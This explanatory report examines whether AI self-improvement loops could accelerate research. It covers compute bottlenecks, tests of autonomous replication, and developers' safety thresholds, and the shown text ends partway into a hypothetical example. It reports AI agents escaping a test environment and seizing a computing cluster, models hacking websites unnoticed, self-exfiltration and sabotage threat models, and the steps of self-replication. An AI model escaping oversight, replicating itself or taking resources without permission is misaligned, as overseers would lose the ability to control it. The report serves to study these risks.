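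Suppose a company starts with one unit each of compute and labour, which count equally, and gets one unit of research effort. AI then increases its labour a hundredfold. In the standard formula, research effort rises about thirtyfold if σ = 2. If σ = 0.5, it rises only 1.98-fold, and no amount of labour could more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to the growth model with a fixed number of chips. If σ is above 1, explosive growth requires λ to exceed β, as before. If σ is exactly 1, labour's share of λ must exceed β, so with the λ of 1.2 and β of 1 used earlier, labour would need a weight of more than five sixths. If σ is below 1, explosive growth requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone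 could then have set off an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their estimates of staff numbers, wages, training compute and chip rental prices gave them 27 company-years of data. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that would suggest the two are good substitutes. On this reading, they estimate σ at 2.58.

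But testing an idea at close to full scale took far more compute in 2024 than in 2014, because the largest models had grown so much. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies did not replace experiments with staff. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

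So the same data support a strong loop or hardly any loop, depending on whether researchers need a certain amount of compute or a certain number of large experiments. The second assumption seems closer to how AI research works, because some algorithms only show their value at scale. However, its estimate rests on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the split between research and training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments, which is central to the second version, never changed. The first estimate is also sensitive to method. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated compute prices differently.

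Several replies to the compute objection don't depend on these estimates. One is that AI could get better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu allow for extrapolation from small runs, but treat its usefulness as fixed. If each generation of AI extrapolated better than the last, the same chips would yield more and more useful experiments, but nobody has shown that this will happen.

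Another reply is that better algorithms may help little without more compute. Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme case, capability might equal compute multiplied by either software quality or compute, whichever is smaller. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising software quality to 1,000 without adding compute leaves capability at 100, so a feedback loop running on fixed hardware would stall immediately.

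Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may have found algorithms of this kind because they were looking for them. A company that expects ten times as many chips next year has little reason to study what works best with this year's supply. If its supply were fixed, it might focus its research on small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This reply is reasonable, but it is a prediction about conditions that no frontier company has yet faced.

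AI research can also run short of good ideas, not just compute. METR measured how much AI agents gained from larger budgets when they tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run, but they seem to have run out of good ideas on a problem where experiments are cheap, and more chips wouldn't fix that.

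### Is the loop already sustaining itself?

In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and their colleagues, most of them economists, examine whether AI progress now meets the condition for "self-sustaining acceleration". They use this term for progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical case where capabilities become infinite in a finite time.

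Their central loop has three steps. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. For each step they need an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the three gives the strength of the loop:

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability

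Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. Otherwise it fades.

They use the r of 1 described above for returns to research, and assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as doubling training compute. Past models gained about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each doubling of compute. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

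Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive. Nobody has published a measurement of that gain, so Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period and a fourfold uplift by the end, as reported by Anthropic's own staff. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

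They conclude that the loop is not currently self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger. The 9% figure is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely exaggerated. An engineer's uplift also overstates the gain in research effort, which depends on experiments as well. A twofold uplift, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would give only about 4% per point.

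But the gain per point may have been higher recently than the average over all 16 points. Suppose the first ten points raised productivity to 1.5 times its original level and the last six raised it to 4 times. The recent gain would then be about 16% per point, slightly above the threshold. The assumption about r matters just as much. If algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year, as the highest estimate suggests, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so even the 9% average would exceed it. If research effort is growing more than threefold a year, however, r is lower and the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

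The calculation is therefore good evidence that the loop was not obviously running away by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence that it was safely below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and ask companies to publish the training compute of recent models and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. They also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would measure σ directly but be expensive. Asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, or twice the compute, would be a cheap way to start.

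Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. The loop needs AI to get better at finding algorithms, which it could do without improving at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration before a broad one, mainly in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. A narrow acceleration would affect the economy less than a broad one, but it would probably still improve AI's hacking skills.

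### Slower loops through money and chips

The software loop can turn quickly because a company can use a better algorithm as soon as it has tested it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1% without requiring any changes at a factory.

AI can also bring in more compute, though this takes longer. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for chips. OpenAI calls its version of this a flywheel, in which more efficient infrastructure leads to better models, more customers and further investment. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the strength of these loops adds to that of the software loop. A software loop that would fade on fixed hardware could therefore keep accelerating if progress brought in money for chips fast enough. Local opposition can limit this investment. According to the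 same paper, it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

AI can also help design the chips. In November 2026, OpenAI described using its models on Jalapeño, its first custom chip, and on products from the chipmaker AMD. The models rewrote the code that specifies a chip's circuits, and software from the design-tool company Synopsys checked that each rewritten block still worked correctly. Engineers estimate that the models' proposed changes to Jalapeño shrank the basic circuit cells by about 13% in one major unit and 10% in another. On AMD's flagship graphics processor, the models improved a combined measure of power use, performance and area by up to 14% over heavily optimised designs. OpenAI describes this as about a year of progress in less than five months.

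These are real engineering gains. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing, and OpenAI confirmed the Jalapeño savings in working silicon. But "up to 14%" is the best result, and the Jalapeño savings apply to two units, so neither figure measures how much faster a whole chip became. OpenAI also did not disclose which models did the work for AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Even if the full 14% became extra computing power on every new chip, it would match only about forty days of that growth.

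OpenAI also tested five successive models on two small open-source processors, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best on both. All five scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved the existing one. Designing from scratch may have taken less creativity than it seems, because the models could drop features that did little for their scores. Designs could also take up to sixteen times the original area and still pass, which no commercial chipmaker would accept.

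The bigger difference from software is the delay between a good design and useful hardware. OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when engineers send the finished design to the factory. The hardware analyst Jon Peddie counts about sixteen months, from a blank sheet in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. By August 2026, nine months after tape-out, OpenAI still expected only a limited number of Jalapeño systems that year and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Even if AI cut the design stage to a week, the company would still have to wait for the factory.

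Jalapeño also has a limited role in the loop. It runs existing models and isn't designed to train new ones, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for training. More Jalapeño chips would let the company run more AI researchers, but wouldn't give them more computing power to train test models, which is what will be scarce if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right.

### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

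Some critics think the phrase "recursive self-improvement" is misleading. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. He argues that recent models' large gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, don't show progress in the other abilities a system would need to improve itself, such as choosing a worthwhile question or noticing that an approach has failed. People currently supply much of that judgement, and an improvement loop without them needs an automatic signal to take its place.

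He also expects a closed loop to become repetitive. AI agents working together are usually copies of one model, so they tend to converge on the same ideas. He compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker until the sound turns into noise. As evidence, he cites a small experiment in which agents tackled research questions from unpublished human papers. The agents handled the engineering but didn't respond well to feedback and kept going when their approach had clearly failed.

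The objection to the word is fair, but the argument for a feedback loop doesn't depend on a single machine rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people, AI agents, automatic graders and computing hardware could form the loop together if the improvements from one cycle increase the capacity to make more. The growth model also includes only research effort and its results, with no "self". The same paper shares some of Salvaggio's caution, noting that greater use of AI in research isn't evidence of a sustained loop and that improving one component doesn't necessarily improve a system's general ability to do research.

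Salvaggio's point about repetition is more serious, because it affects λ. A thousand copies of one model may all try the same ten ideas, whereas human researchers differ in their training and hunches. If so, extra AI researchers would add much less than the same number of extra people, and the values of r estimated from human research would be too high for AI. However, copies can share every result instantly, and a developer can instruct them to pursue different approaches. The agents in Chen and colleagues' safety experiment did as well without human ideas as with them, but a program scored each of their attempts, and Salvaggio's doubts are mainly about research that has no such score.

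## How does this capability differ from autonomy?

A model that speeds up research inside a company relies on that company for chips, electricity and money. In 2023, evaluators began by testing whether a model could support itself without a company. OpenAI's first safety framework put the two abilities under the heading "autonomy", and some developers still use the word for both.

### Autonomous replication and adaptation

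ARC Evals, now called METR, ran these early tests. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defined autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) as the ability to do four things unaided. The system must make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime. It must turn money or other resources into computing power. It must install its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) on new machines and improve itself. It must also notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

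The definition does not require a model to escape from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues left this out so the threshold would still be useful if somebody leaked or stole the weights. They worried that once a model could support itself, it would be very hard to set an upper bound on the harm it might do. Testers would have to guess what a million copies could achieve in several years from what one copy achieves in an afternoon. The copies could earn money to run more copies, and possibly train more advanced successors. Even crude crimes such as blackmail could do serious harm at that scale.

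The team gave 12 tasks to four agents, three built on GPT-4 and one on an early Claude. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to stealing a consenting student's login with a phishing email. All were meant to be easier than ARA, so a model capable of ARA should have passed nearly all of them. The agents completed only the easiest ones. One agent took more than a hundred actions on the phishing task, but it researched a different person with the same name and tailored the email to them. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from ARA, but they did not think the tests could rule out ARA in the next generation of models, or even in the same models after more training.

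One of the two hardest tasks in this early test of autonomy was to retrain LLaMA, an open model, to handle longer texts. This is small-scale AI research, so even then, testing autonomy partly meant testing research skill.

### How the frameworks changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, had four main risk categories. The last was model autonomy, particularly whether a model could escape its programmers' control (Dawn, 2023). The framework had no separate category for self-improvement or for self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the company, but *Which risk categories and concepts will be explicitly tracked* (2023), a prediction-market question from the time, notes that it covered both.

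OpenAI separated AI self-improvement from autonomy in April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*. Self-improvement became one of three "Tracked Categories", alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyber attacks, on the grounds that it could make human control harder. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) went on a separate list of "Research Categories". According to *OpenAI sharpens focus on safety with updated Preparedness Framework*, these could lead to severe harm but did not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. The split is a little awkward, because a model can't automate a long research project unless it can work alone for a long time.

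Other companies made similar changes. METR's first comparison of developers' policies, in August 2024, listed thresholds for both autonomous replication and automated AI research. By 2025, when METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, there were twelve policies. Automated AI research was one of the three most common threats in them, while only some covered autonomous replication. Magic, a company that builds coding models, listed the two separately. Microsoft counted AI research as part of "advanced autonomy". Google DeepMind had one set of levels for machine learning research and another for misalignment, but no autonomy category. It says it picks its levels by identifying the main routes to severe harm and the minimum abilities each requires. Dropping autonomy as a category makes sense under that approach, since autonomy contributes to several routes but isn't one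 itself.

Anthropic's terminology is harder to follow. METR's comparison lists the category in Anthropic's 2025 policy as "Autonomous AI Research and Development". But METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) calls the corresponding threshold the "ASL-4 Autonomy threshold" (ASL-4 is a level on Anthropic's scale of safeguards). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, then used "autonomy" to cover both sabotage by an AI system ("Autonomy threat model 1") and automated research ("Autonomy threat model 2").

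According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, the August 2026 report keeps this arrangement. Its first autonomy threat model is now misalignment in high-stakes settings, and automated research is still the second. Both reports list self-exfiltration as one of eight pathways to harm under the first threat model.

"Autonomy" is a misleading label for the second threat model, because Anthropic's description of the danger includes research that stays under human control but upsets the balance of power within or between countries. hugobowne's *Autonomy Threat Models* summarises the April 2026 version, which covered systems that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. A system could dramatically accelerate that work without much autonomy.

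### Four combinations of autonomy and research skill

The agents of 2023 had little autonomy and little research skill. They could neither keep themselves running without human help nor do much to improve a model, though a criminal could have used one to draft phishing emails.

A system with high autonomy and little research skill would be like a computer worm that can make money. It might run scams, rent servers with the proceeds and move elsewhere when a provider shut it down. The threat is a growing population of copies that nobody can switch off. One advantage for defenders is that the copies wouldn't get much more capable unless they obtained a better model.

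A model could instead have great research skill and little autonomy. It could reliably spot the flaw in an experiment or pick the best of forty ideas, but a person would have to launch every run. Claude Mythos Preview came somewhat close to this when it suggested better next steps to Anthropic researchers who had taken a wrong turn. Such a model won't escape, but it may speed up its users so much that they reach dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared defences, or get far ahead of every rival. A government with its own AI researchers would gain a lot by stealing it, much more than a criminal gang without any.

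A system with both AI research ability and autonomy could run a research programme for months. The agents in Chen and colleagues' safety experiment did something like this on a small scale, devising and testing training methods for up to 48 hours on problems that a program could score. If such a system were misaligned, it could shape its successors while nobody was checking, and an escaped copy could keep improving itself if it got access to enough chips.

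### Acceleration without autonomy

An AI needs autonomy to fully automate research, because by definition no person does any of the work. But it can accelerate research without autonomy, for example by helping a team drop bad ideas early, even if it never finishes anything alone. An evaluator who looks only for full automation could therefore miss a large acceleration, an objection METR raised to Anthropic's February report.

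Full automation also doesn't guarantee acceleration. Suppose a team has enough compute for 100 experiments a month, and 10 of them lead to an improvement. An agent then fully automates the planning, running and interpretation of all 100, but chooses them no better than the staff did. The company saves on salaries but still gets 10 improvements a month. This assumes that compute was the bottleneck. If chips had been sitting idle because the staff couldn't keep up, the agent would also speed up progress. An evaluator who looks only for full automation could miss a large acceleration that happens without it, an objection METR raised to Anthropic's February report.

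A fully automated researcher also needs only part of what Kinniment and colleagues meant by ARA. It has to notice when an approach has failed and change course, perhaps many times over several weeks, but the company provides its money and servers. A model operating on its own would have to obtain these itself, and might have to convince a cloud provider that it was a legitimate customer, which has nothing to do with research.

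### Why evaluators still test them together

The UK's AI Security Institute groups AI research and self-replication together in its tests. The "autonomy skills" in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* include simplified versions of both, along with more basic skills that lead to hazardous ones.

AI research tasks are used to test autonomy partly because they are convenient. A realistic research task can take a skilled person hours or days, so an agent has to plan, debug and recover from mistakes, as it would in any long task. The result is also hard to fake. If the task is to make a training run faster, a program can time the run, so a plausible write-up won't be enough. Agents do sometimes cheat, but the tester controls the machines and can check for cheating.

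The phishing task of 2023 was much more awkward to run. Human overseers had to redirect the agent's emails to themselves, act out the student's replies and judge whether the attempt had succeeded. Research tasks seldom prompt refusals, but here the overseers had to override ten, about 6% of the agent's actions, because the test was meant to measure ability and the models had learned to turn down unethical requests.

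The way companies use their models also connects the two abilities. Anthropic's February report argues that a company would probably let models as capable as its research scientists do major technical work with very little oversight. Anthropic considers serious sabotage highly plausible in that situation, depending on the models' goals and on how well people monitor them. So companies are likely to give more autonomy to a model that is good at research, whether or not it could survive outside the company. Anthropic's earlier policy made a formal link of this kind. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that it included commitments on misalignment for future models that passed the capability threshold for AI research.

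### Can models replicate themselves?

The AI Security Institute built *RepliBench*, the most detailed public test of self-replication, because there was little empirical evidence on the subject. It divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing them on new machines, and staying there for a long time. It has 86 tasks in 20 families.

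The institute tested five frontier models. They could start machines at cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy out model weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass cloud providers' identity checks for new customers and to set up agents that kept running reliably. According to *RepliBench*, the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time but were improving rapidly.

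A model with a high average score may still be unable to replicate itself from start to finish. TakeoverBench's *RepliBench* page lists a score of 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a model had an independent 68% chance of succeeding at each of the four parts, it would complete all four only about 21% of the time. A model that always failed the identity check could never replicate by renting servers, however well it did on everything else.

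A model could avoid the identity check by breaking into other people's machines. Live in the Future discusses a 2026 experiment on self-replication with success rates from 6% to 81%. Security researchers objected that the targets were weak. Real companies isolate parts of their networks, patch software automatically, and guard machines with expensive chips most closely. This is a strong reason not to treat 81% as the chance of success in the real world. It is less reassuring about the future, because models are getting better at hacking, although defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws.

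Few results have been published for newer models. The AI Security Institute ran RepliBench on five leading models in the third quarter of 2025 and found that several of the abilities it tests were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described the increases as fast. But by April 2026, TakeoverBench had gone 13 months without a new score. Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), has only five tasks, which test whether a model can replicate using ordinary command-line tools. None of this is recent enough to show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

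In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and took over a computing cluster. They obtained resources without permission, which is one part of replication, but they are not known to have set up lasting copies of themselves elsewhere.

Anthropic argues that it would detect a model copying itself out and could limit the damage. The blogger thezvi doubts this, pointing out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions in an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI. This is a serious monitoring failure, but it doesn't show that a model could have stolen its own weights. Weights are very large files, so moving them unnoticed should be harder than visiting a website.

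### When one test has to do for both

Developers who judge research skill from tests of autonomy will underestimate a model that is an excellent research assistant but keeps failing on long tasks. The tests can also become too easy. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessors had already saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy evaluations, scoring too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. Anthropic's case that the risk was very low came to depend on whether Opus 4.6 could easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. This question is more relevant to automation, but it still leaves out acceleration.

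A model that is poor at research may still be able to survive on its own, because running scams and renting servers may turn out to be much easier than designing a better training method. A developer that tracks only AI research could therefore publish a model's weights without having to consider whether the copies could support themselves. The two abilities probably improve together to some extent, because both depend on general skill with software and on recovering from mistakes. But research benchmarks don't test anything like getting past identity checks or committing fraud.

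METR notes that Anthropic's February report also treats AI research as an early indicator of automated research in every field, because it is the field Anthropic understands best. Progress in other fields may lag well behind. For the August report, Anthropic interviewed one person in robotics, who estimated that AI had sped up research there by about 10%. In biotechnology, language models were estimated to have barely shortened development so far, because much of the work is physical. Speedups in AI research may be an early sign of what is coming in those fields, but they are probably larger than the speedups there so far.

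The two abilities also call for different precautions. Stricter identity checks at cloud providers would make it harder for a model to rent its own servers, but they would do nothing about a company whose researchers were working twice as fast with a model's help.

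## Where do developers draw the line?

A developer can set a threshold based on whom AI could replace, such as a junior researcher or a whole team, or on how fast AI progress has become. Testers can check whether a model could replace people before anyone relies on it, but this would miss a model that speeds up research a great deal without replacing anyone. A threshold based on the rate of progress covers every kind of speed-up, but a company may only be able to confirm months later that it has been crossed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all combine the two approaches in some way, but their thresholds are quite different.

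### OpenAI: an assistant, then a fivefold speed-up

OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still assesses self-improvement against the High level. GPT-6.2 Astra was the company's first externally released model to meet that level.

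A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it helps the company's researchers about as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The threshold measures uplift, so the model doesn't have to replace anyone or finish a project alone.

Such an assistant might speed up progress less than its effect on each researcher suggests. Suppose it doubles each researcher's contribution and so doubles total research effort. In the growth model described earlier, with the *GATE* value of 0.4 for λ, software would improve about 1.3 times as fast (2^0.4). The speedup would probably be even smaller if developers didn't also add chips for experiments.

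OpenAI's Critical threshold is much further away. It applies to a system that can fully automate AI research, as shown by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is an agent that performs as a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI would have to sustain this pace, for example four weeks per generation, for several months.

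By the time OpenAI could confirm the lagging indicator, four months at five times the 2024 pace would have produced 20 months of progress. The leading indicator should give more notice, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has not explained how a "superhuman research-scientist" differs from models that already beat people at narrow tasks. The objection is fair, because an agent might design experiments better than any scientist and still be mediocre at choosing a research direction. OpenAI could defend either counting that agent as a superhuman research-scientist or not counting it.

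### Anthropic: from a junior researcher to the whole staff

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. The higher one was a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", which combines growth in training compute with improvements in algorithms.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy.

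Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, sets its current threshold at AI that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. It has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic acknowledges that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, which probably suits current models best and is easier to assess. It will consider the current threshold met in either of two cases.

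Anthropic draws one line at the point where its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Its August 2026 Risk Report uses an internal test called CoBench to help judge whether a model has reached that point. According to thezvi, the test measures how many problems from Anthropic's past research a model can trace to their root cause, and Anthropic thinks a model that scores 85% could replace its research staff. That score can only be a rough guide, because finding the cause of a known problem is a small part of the staff's work.

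The other case is "dramatic acceleration", and it has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes, or expects, AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the baseline rate.
- The new rate is double both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest such rate it has observed over at least three model generations.
- Automated research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or better general productivity.
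- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress from the 2018–2024 period into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant AI progress.

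The July revision addressed a harder case, in which AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose chips become scarce and the easy ideas run out, so that the rate of progress would have halved without AI, but AI keeps it at its old level. AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been otherwise, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the other factors might keep cancelling out the gains from AI, in which case progress would not speed up.

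That is reasonable if the worry is that dangerous capabilities will arrive before defences, since defenders would have as much time as before. It is less reasonable if the worry is loss of oversight. The company in this example would depend on AI for half its progress, and a misaligned model would have many opportunities to corrupt the research even though the pace hadn't changed.

Anthropic says the threshold is an attempt to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that this has been hard to define in measurable terms. The August report treats a doubling as a possible early warning. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic says it is most concerned about an effective scaleup of 10³ to 10¹⁰ times within a year.

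In an example from Anthropic's policy, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so the effective scaleup is 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold scaleup. On the same scale, a thousandfold scaleup is about 3.1 years of progress in one year, and a ten-billionfold scaleup is about 10.5 years. OpenAI's fivefold rate would give 9^5, or roughly 59,000-fold, which is in the range that worries Anthropic most.

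thezvi finds the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. His objection is to how companies treat thresholds in general. He expects them to change or ignore a line that a seemingly harmless model crosses, and to act on obvious danger even when a model hasn't technically crossed one. The original purpose was to agree in advance on what would happen at each line. Anthropic had sensible reasons for its revisions, but dropping the entry-level threshold just as it became hard to rule out does weaken the policy as an advance commitment.

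### Google DeepMind, and who leaves the category out

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate critical capability levels, its term for capability thresholds, for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has already made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. A model reaches the automation level if it could fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at a roughly comparable total cost.

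Google DeepMind's cost condition is stricter than Anthropic's, because a model that costs four times as much as the staff would satisfy Anthropic's condition but presumably not Google DeepMind's. The phrase "any team" is ambiguous. If it means every team, the level is close to Anthropic's test of replacing the whole research staff. If one team is enough, a model could reach the level much earlier by automating a small team that does routine work.

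Amazon also has a threshold for automated AI research, which a model reaches if it can replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks. The threshold doesn't cover models that speed up research while people remain involved. Magic lists AI research among its threats, and Microsoft includes it under advanced autonomy. Microsoft rates models from low to critical using verbal descriptions instead of fixed scores, because it wants flexibility while understanding of these risks is still developing.

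The other policies in METR's comparison don't list AI research as a separate threat. xAI has two broad categories, malicious use and loss of control, and Naver's are similar. G42 names biological and cyber threats in its initial list. Cohere and NVIDIA focus more than most of the others on risks in particular fields of use, so their omission is less surprising.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and assesses whether a model would substantially contribute to a scenario that leads to one. This approach may explain why AI research isn't one of the framework's main areas, since faster research can contribute to a catastrophe but isn't one itself. Meta promises to expedite updates to its reports on internal use if it finds an "unprecedentedly rapid increase" in relevant capabilities.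 This commitment could cover some of the same cases as a threshold for research acceleration, but Meta doesn't quantify the increase.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has no separate category for self-improvement. It sets risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI singles out the same four risks, which probably explains why the document differs from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The code requires companies that sign it to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify. Anthropic's difficulties suggest that such tiers would be hard to define for AI research.

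### Two proposals from outside the companies

The 2025 expert workshop behind the paper by Clymer and colleagues agreed on two thresholds. A company crosses Threshold One when AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". It meets this condition if giving up its agents would reduce the productivity of its software research more than laying off half of its researchers and software engineers would.

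This test is clever because it doesn't require anyone to count tasks or decide who deserves credit for joint work. But it can produce odd results when compute is scarce. If we treat staff as the only source of research effort and again use a λ of 0.4, laying off half of them cuts progress by only about 24%. Losing agents that had raised progress by about a third would then slow progress more than laying off half the staff. The company would cross the threshold even though the agents were doing far less than most of the research.

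A company crosses Threshold Two when AI agents can rapidly improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities, with little compute and little human help. Clymer and colleagues define "rapidly" as within about a year, and "catastrophic" as enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. "Little human help" means no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills could provide.

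"Little compute" means less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training. A system that needed 50 times as much would qualify, but hardly any thief could supply that much compute. The definition therefore includes some systems that would be dangerous only if a very large company or a state had them.

Threshold Two is much more closely connected to harm than a rate of progress is, but nobody can safely test it directly. Clymer and colleagues describe both thresholds as communication tools that do not trigger action. They wanted researchers and policymakers to agree on what to prepare for, and warned that most of the necessary safety practices take more than two years to put in place.

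The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that works on emerging security problems, takes a different approach. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* aims to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and to identify which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

It makes sense for the line to depend on how a company uses a model as well as on what the model can do. One company might use a model to write training code that people review, while another lets the same model choose experiments, judge the results and train its successor. A capability test would give the same score at both companies, though only the second is close to a closed loop. But a company can change how it uses a model in an afternoon. If safeguards take years to build, a developer that starts on them only after that change will be too late, so a line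 based on use has to be combined with a capability threshold.

### One laboratory, many verdicts

The table compares the main thresholds. "Before" means a company could in principle detect the capability before it speeds up research, and "after" means the speed-up must already have happened.

| Threshold | What it measures | Baseline | Multiple | Before or after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Help equal to an assistant for each researcher | 2024 | None | After, though tests may predict it |
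| OpenAI Critical, leading | An agent better than human research scientists | Human scientists | None | Before |
| OpenAI Critical, lagging | Rate of progress | 2024 | 5x for several months | After |
| Anthropic, earlier lower threshold | An entry-level worker replaced | Entry-level staff | None | Before |
| Anthropic, February 2026 wording | Rate of progress | 2018–2024 | 2x | Either |
| Anthropic now, substitution | The whole research staff replaced | Current staff, at up to 5x the cost | None | Before |
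| Anthropic now, acceleration | Rate of progress | Expected and fastest rates without significant AI help | 2x | Either |
| Google DeepMind acceleration | Rate of progress | Historical rate | "Substantial" | After |
| Google DeepMind automation | A team replaced | Google's teams, at similar cost | None | Before |
| Amazon | Researchers replaced | Human researchers | None | Before |
| Workshop, Threshold One | Value of agents compared with half the staff | The company's present output | None | Either |
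| Workshop, Threshold Two | Ability to reach catastrophic capabilities | Frontier training compute | None | Before |

A hypothetical laboratory has 200 researchers. In 2024 its models were gaining 10 points a year on a capabilities index, the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much. They now gain 20 points a year. The laboratory's staff and compute have kept growing at the same pace as before, so AI is the likely cause of the speedup. Agents write nearly all the code and catch many mistakes, but people still choose every experiment.

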